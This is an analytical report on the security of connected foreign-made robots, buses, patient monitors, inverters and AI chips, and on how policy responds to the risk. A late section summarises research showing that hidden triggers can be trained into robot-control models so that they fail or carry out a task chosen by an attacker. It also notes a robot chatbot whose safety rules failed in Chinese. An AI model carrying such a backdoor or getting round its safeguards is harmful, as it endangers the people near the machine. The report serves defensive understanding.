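Critics can fairly answer that none of the three incidents shows a foreign government using a robot against its owner. Independent researchers or a curious customer found all three weaknesses, which look more like careless engineering than preparation for an attack. Supporters of the ban reply that governments should not have to wait for an attack, and that access controlled by the manufacturer would leave few traces. This is a good reply for machines made in China, but it doesn't justify applying the same rule to machines made in Switzerland. And if the Vision 60 qualifies as American-made, the ban would not have kept it out, even though its published flaws are as bad as Unitree's.

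A Chinese ministry accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies, according to RTHK (2026). The ministry has an obvious interest in that view, but the technology reporter Sean Hollister, cited by FindLaw, also sees a possible second motive, which is to press foreign companies to manufacture in the United States. This motive is fairly open, since the application form asks for the square footage of new factory space. Supporters can argue that domestic factories are themselves a security measure, and Skydio's experience supports them. But moving production to Texas does not fix a Bluetooth flaw if the company keeps the same software.

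The effect on allies is harder to defend. Like China's Unitree, Switzerland's ANYbotics must get approval for any new robot it builds at home. Sidley notes that parts from allied countries don't count toward the test's 65 percent threshold, although the Pentagon's own purchasing rules give credit for them. An American company that replaces a Chinese gearbox with a Japanese one therefore gets no closer to the threshold, even though it has become less dependent on China.

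One advantage of a universal rule is that a Chinese company can't avoid it by moving final assembly to Vietnam. Conditional Approvals also make the rule less strict, and Morrison Foerster finds that companies approved for other products are mostly from the United States or allied countries. But the Commerce Department has already written a narrower rule for a similar problem in connected cars. Its restrictions apply to technology linked to China or Russia and take effect by model year. A similar rule for robots would have dealt with Chinese control over updates more directly and spared most allied companies the paperwork.

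The ban also leaves robots with known flaws on sale. A Go2 with an old authorization can still enter the country, but a redesigned successor with better security cannot. Over time this could make the Unitree robots in American hands less secure than those elsewhere, because some flaws can only be fixed with new hardware. The usual defense is that recalling older robots would punish owners who bought them lawfully, as Florida's police have experienced. That justifies leaving owned machines in service, but it is a weaker reason to keep importing more. The FCC could stop those imports, as its proposal on "military-grade" drones shows.

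Researchers may also lose access to the machines. Chinese analysts quoted by Ma warn that the restrictions could slow American robotics research. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has suggested cutting the number of foreign robots a company can import for research and development from 4,000 to 40, which lends the warning some support. Forty is enough for a security laboratory that wants to take a few apart, but it could be far too few for a company that supplies universities with teaching robots. Many of the flaws that the government now cites were discovered by people who owned the robots and were free to experiment on them.

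The update argument would best support a rule about who writes, signs and delivers a robot's software, but the Buy American test is based on where the robot is assembled and what its parts cost. A robot made in Hangzhou usually has software from Hangzhou too, but a company could pass the test without reducing foreign control over updates. The Pentagon can ask about software when it considers an exemption, but a robot that passes the test doesn't need one, so nobody applying this rule asks about its software.

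### Rules in Japan and the European Union

Japan chose a narrower approach. In 2020 its government decided that ministries would screen drones for security risks before buying them, starting in April 2021, and would replace risky ones in sensitive work. The policy did not name China, but observers generally assumed it was aimed at Chinese drones. It applied only to government work, so farmers, builders and hobbyists could still buy what they liked. A ministry can therefore reject a drone on secret evidence without banning it for everyone else.

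The European Union regulates the whole market, as the United States does, but its Cyber Resilience Act bars insecure robots wherever they are made, so a secure Chinese robot can still be sold there. The act does little about a maker that might misuse its own updates, which is the risk the American ban tries to address. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed letting the EU restrict high-risk suppliers from countries of concern in critical sectors. If that becomes law, some Chinese robots in Europe would have to pass tests of both security and origin, whereas the FCC's ban imposes no security test on robots that pass its test of origin.

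## Similar disputes over buses, medical monitors, inverters and AI chips

Norway has not banned Chinese buses, so the companies that run them have had to judge the risk themselves. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, has checked its buses more closely than most buyers of police robots have checked their robots. In the summer of 2025 it isolated two electric buses inside a mountain and had experts examine what outsiders could do to them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL.

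### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, that Yutong used to send software updates to each of its buses and diagnose faults. The connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop a bus or make it unusable. Ruter said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that nobody could drive the bus remotely, and that its cameras were not online. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus.

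Ruter lost interest in the VDL bus because it could not receive updates over the air. Comparing the two buses therefore reveals little about how Chinese and European makers differ, because the buses differed in age as well as origin. A new European bus would have made a fairer comparison. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the new Mercedes eIntouro also takes updates over the air.

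The experts also found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other customers use. The provider has fixed them. As with the Go1 robot's tunnel, the buyer had probably never heard of the supplier it depended on.

Yutong told the newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control was "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, the company said that the communications unit had no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It said that updates needed the operator's approval and affected only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, and that it kept European data on Amazon's servers in Frankfurt. Much of this is compatible with Ruter's findings, since Ruter never said that Yutong could steer a bus. But the two companies seem to disagree about whether the connection reaches the power supply, which a bus needs in order to move. Ruter's findings carry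 more weight than a general denial because it examined the bus itself, but its published summary has too little technical detail for an outsider to resolve the disagreement.

Ruter kept its buses, more than 100 of which are Yutongs. It found that only one path led from outside to a bus's critical functions, so the bus was easy to isolate. It began building firewalls, tightened its requirements for future purchases and arranged to delay incoming signals so it could examine updates before they reached a bus.

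The last measure may be harder than it sounds because the maker controls the update process and encrypts it, so the operator cannot see what an update does (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026, *Et SIM-kort fra eller til løser ikke sikkerhetsutfordringen*). A firewall can hold back an encrypted file but cannot read it. Ruter could still test each update on one bus before releasing it to the rest.

Breivik and Tjomsland responded to claims in the Norwegian press that an operator could solve the problem by removing the SIM card. Tjomsland works on the project that tested the buses. According to the article, the testers never demonstrated that removing the card would work and suggested only disconnecting the whole communications module. A bus can also receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite, and a maker can build a SIM into a chip where nobody would notice it. More tests were due in the autumn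 of 2026.

### How other operators update the same maker's buses

Yutong's buses in Canberra never had over-the-air updates switched on. Chris Steel, a minister in the territory's government, told its parliament that the operator installs updates itself in a controlled environment, and that the European reports named a model that the supplier does not sell in Australia.

British officials took longer to answer. In the House of Lords in January 2026, a member said he understood that officials had confirmed a security flaw in Chinese buses. The transport minister Lord Hendy replied that his department was still looking into it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In May the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Yutong had made about 600 of England's 30,000 buses and that mechanics updated them in garages, not remotely,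 according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). Yutong and its British dealer had said the same the previous November, in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025).

If these accounts are right, buses, at least, can work without a permanent connection to their maker, though Yutong still writes the updates.

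In Denmark, the Copenhagen operator Movia commissioned an assessment from the consultancy EY, which in September 2026 found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cybersecurity risk than others. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that Yutong's documents met all the criteria for software updates. But EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus, and a maker that wanted to misuse its updates could give the same answers. Movia also had a financial reason to welcome the result, because it had estimated that buying European buses instead would cost an extra 13 million to 26 million kroner a year (roughly $2 million to $4 million). It plans to ask for clearer contract terms on remote access and updates, which would be useful whether or not Chinese buses pose a greater risk.

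Norway's transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, thinks strict environmental rules have helped increase the share of buses from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation. In August 2026 it proposed guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission requirement where needed for security. The consultation closed on November 19. Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) quotes the transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, on the need to avoid depending on one supplier or one country. The exemption would help with that by widening the choice of makers, but it would do little about remote access because, as Breivik and Tjomsland point out, modern diesel buses also run on software.

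### The Contec patient monitor

Ruter knew who was at the other end of its connection, but this was unclear for the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that tracks vital signs such as heart rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure. Contec is a Chinese company that sells to hospitals and clinics in the United States and Europe, sometimes through dealers who put their own name on the monitor. On January 30, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*.

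CISA had tested three versions of the firmware and found the same two functions in each. One tried to download files from a fixed internet address and overwrite the monitor's software with them, without checking where they came from. The other sent patient data to the same address once the monitor had started. Public records showed that the address belonged to a university, with no apparent connection to Contec or any hospital. When CISA set up a simulated network and an invented patient, the monitor immediately began sending the patient's data.

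CISA thought it very unlikely that the first function was a clumsy way of installing updates. A normal update mechanism checks that files are intact and records which version it has installed, and this one did neither. Contec sent CISA two draft fixes. The second left the monitor's network port off at startup, but the suspect function turned it back on.

Claroty, a security company that works on medical and industrial equipment, bought a monitor, read its firmware and found the same functions. Claroty's *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?* reports that Contec's manual gives the address and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring computer, where staff can watch several patients at once. If a hospital does this, the data stays on its own network. Contec's mistake was to choose a public address that belonged to somebody else instead of one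 reserved for private networks. If a hospital has not set up the central computer as instructed, its monitors may try to connect to that address over the internet.

Claroty's explanation is better. A company that wanted to steal patient data would be unlikely to print the destination in the manual, and it is more likely that somebody borrowed the university's address than that the university collects blood pressure readings. Contec's disclosure was also much better than Unitree's, since Unitree only left the Go1's tunnel program where an owner could find it. CISA saw the monitor try to reach the university but never saw it succeed, and Claroty found no server there offering files.

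The case for carelessness is incomplete, however. A hospital cannot tell from a printed address that the monitor may fetch and install software from it. Claroty could trigger the update function only by pressing a button while the monitor started, but it also reported a hidden function in a separate update program that ignored the hospital's network settings. CISA added that flaw to its advisory in February 2025. At its own conference in 2022, Claroty had demonstrated an attack that used the monitor's design to fake a patient's vital signs. The firmware Contec sent CISA in December 2024 still had that design.

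Hospitals could protect patients without knowing whether the flaw was deliberate, but the two diagnoses led to different advice. CISA passed on a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommendation to stop using any monitor that relied on remote monitoring. Claroty advised blocking the outside addresses, and told hospitals that needed the central computer how to keep the traffic on their own network while they looked for a safer replacement. The difference is large for a ward with one nurse and a dozen patients. When CISA published its warning, no fix was available and the FDA knew of no injuries, deaths or security incidents caused by the flaw.

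### Unexplained radios in Chinese inverters

Anyone with a Contec monitor could check CISA's findings, as Claroty did. Outsiders have not been able to check the most alarming report about Chinese inverters, which convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into alternating current for the grid.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart grid equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. One of its two sources said experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers over the previous nine months. Inverters normally have a connection for updates and maintenance, and power companies usually put a firewall in front of it, according to the text republished by TechCentral. A hidden cellular radio could bypass the firewall because its traffic would not pass through the owner's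 network.

Reuters did not name either source or identify any manufacturer or model, and it could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The trade publication pv magazine (2025) could not verify the report, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

The lack of detail is a bigger weakness here than it would be for a claim about software, because a radio is a physical object. Somebody who has found one can photograph it, identify the chip and check whether it has power and an antenna. An unlisted radio could also have an innocent explanation, since a maker might use the same circuit board in several products and leave the radio idle in some. The experts may have had good reasons for withholding details, but owners cannot check their own equipment without a model number.

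The same Reuters article reported that someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, and that a commercial dispute followed between the Chinese maker Deye and the American supplier Sol-Ark. Reuters could not establish how many inverters were disabled. This account also relied on unnamed sources, but it did not involve a secret radio or spying. If the account is accurate, customers lost the use of equipment they had bought because a company abroad could still access it remotely.

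The FCC added foreign-made inverters to its list of barred equipment in July 2026. Its notice quoted the reasoning that the inverters' ordinary remote connection "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters" or collect data, and that the United States lacks a secure supply of its own (FCC, 2026). The quoted reasoning did not mention undocumented radios. This is a better argument than the one about hidden radios because anyone can confirm that the connection exists, but it still concerns only what a maker could do, like the arguments about drones and robots.

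In August the agencies refined it by removing inverters that cannot connect to the public grid, because the risk from these was "limited to local impacts", Pillsbury reports. They also added inverters designed to accept a communications part, so that a maker cannot avoid coverage by selling the part separately. It is sensible to distinguish inverters by whether they can connect to the grid. European grid operators plan for the sudden loss of 3 gigawatts of supply, the output of 600,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each. One inverter switching off is a nuisance to one household, but a maker that can send the same update to hundreds of thousands could cause a blackout.

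A hijacked police robot mainly endangers the people near it, but the robot ban has no exemption for machines whose failure would have only local effects. The ban on new models also treats all uses alike. The agencies could reply that a robot can injure someone or film inside a police station, but those risks are a reason to worry about particular uses.

President Trump went further in August 2026 and banned imports of inverters, transformers and other power equipment that could put the grid at risk, according to Norman (2026), in *Trump bans foreign power equipment over national security risks*. When the inverter ban was still a draft, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times and Ma (2026), in *US working on ban targeting Chinese energy inverters*.

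### China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20

A year earlier, China had made a similar accusation against Nvidia. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip it had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and had agreed to let them resume only two weeks before the summons.

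The regulator cited American politicians who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and unnamed American experts who, it said, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating and shutting down chips was mature. It did not describe a flaw or publish a test. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on August 5, its chief security officer, David Reber, said the chips had no kill switches either and argued against ever adding them, because hackers would eventually find and use them.

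In May 2025, U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which in its original form would have required advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported. The White House's AI plan, published eight days before the summons, also recommended exploring location checks. Both proposals were meant to catch smugglers who buy chips in one country and send them on to China.

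A location check can work without satellite positioning. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the exchange takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a round trip takes at least 45 milliseconds, and a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Beijing. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network also causes delays.

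A function like this would reveal roughly where a chip is, but it could not by itself read a customer's data or stop the chip. If the maker documented it, it would not be a backdoor in the sense used here. A Chinese customer might still reasonably worry that a later update would disable the chip after a failed check, since Nvidia writes the firmware and drivers for its chips, as DJI does for its drones.

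China's suspicion had much the same basis as American suspicion of DJI. Each government pointed to a capability that a rival state could use, but published no evidence that the rival had used it. The Chinese regulator could also cite American lawmakers' open proposals for the function it feared, though proposals for future chips are poor evidence of what Nvidia had already built into the H20. The regulator also had a second motive, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

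Later events made the suspicion easier to understand but did not confirm it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to detect diversion to China. The devices were separate from the chips, and Reuters did not report that Nvidia had installed them. In December Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, starting with its newest chips. Optional software is consistent with the company's denial, because customers who install it know it is there. But it also showed that the technology was practical, and a government could one day make it compulsory. The same month, President Trump said he would allow sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. China's regulator appears never to have published technical evidence for its charge.

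### When the update is a trained model

Ruter's experts considered their buses fairly easy to protect because they believed a current bus has about the same functions as a car from 2016. They expected the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and then autonomy. These newer functions, like a robot's ability to recognize a person or climb a staircase, increasingly come from trained models, and an update can replace the models as well as the ordinary code.

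A reviewer with access to a program's source code can compare two versions and read the lines that changed. Something may be well hidden in them, but a programmer can follow each line as an instruction. An AI model's weights are numbers without labels. Retraining can change nearly all of them slightly, and no single number means "stop for a child". OpenVLA, a freely available model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements, has about 7 billion weights, and someone who read them all would still not know how the robot will behave.

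So buyers have to test the model's behavior, and testing can miss a response to a rare input. If a robot misbehaves in one scene out of a million, a laboratory that tries 10,000 randomly chosen scenes has about a 1 percent chance of finding the problem. The chatbot in Unitree's Go2 is a mild, probably accidental example, since its safety rules failed when testers used Chinese.

Researchers have shown that someone can create a gap like this deliberately. In *BadVLA* (2025), Zhou, Tie and colleagues trained hidden behavior into models that control robot arms. The models did their tasks almost as well as before until a chosen trigger appeared in the camera's view, then failed nearly every time. Further training on new data did not remove the behavior. *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (2025) describes a more controlled attack, in which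 an ordinary object in the scene made the robot carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. This worked in 97 percent of trials with the object present and did not reduce performance when the object was absent.

Both teams relied mainly on standard simulated tasks, and a walking robot outdoors sees much messier scenes than a simulated arm at a table. Nobody has publicly reported such a trigger in a commercial robot. The attacker also needs to influence the model's training, which is hard for a stranger but not for the maker or an outside company that trains its models.

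The usual software protections help only partly. A signature proves that the weights came from Unitree or Boston Dynamics, but not what they do. A software inventory can list the model and its version number. Taking a file apart, as OnDefend did with DJI's apps, could show that a model has no network access of its own, but would not reveal how it reacts to a particular object.

A buyer can do better by limiting what the model can do. Ordinary code that an inspector can read could cap the robot's speed and force, keep it inside a set area and handle the emergency stop, regardless of the model's commands. The maker would have to build the robot so that a new model could not override these limits. A police force could also run the old and new models on the same recorded scenes and examine every difference. That would catch many accidental changes, such as a robot that no longer detects glass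 doors, but it would catch a deliberate trigger only if the recordings contained it.

### Slow patching and attackers with AI

All this testing takes time, and delay became riskier in late 2026. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people who combined automated tools with cheap AI models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency did not consider them new in kind. Good ordinary security would have stopped nearly all of them.

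Ordinary security includes installing fixes promptly. Once a fix is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the new software with the old. That work used to take skill and patience, which gave slow owners some protection, but AI reduces the need for both. In October 2026, when word leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites while they dealt with the problem. Many people feared that attackers with AI would act before owners could install the fixes. That fear was partly premature. Five days after the fixes came out, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

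None of this evidence concerns robots, and AI does not help a distant attacker reach a machine that can only be accessed from nearby. The danger is greater for devices that are always online, such as inverters, and for any robot whose control page can be reached from the rest of a police network. Robot makers also seem slower than website owners to fix flaws, since no fixes have been confirmed for recent ones in Unitree's G1 and the Vision 60.

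A police force that holds back each update for a month to check what the maker has changed now takes a bigger risk during that month than it did a year ago. The force could reduce that risk by asking for security fixes as separate, small updates, without new features or a new model. It could then install the fixes within days and take longer to check the rest. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to separate security updates from new functions where technically feasible.
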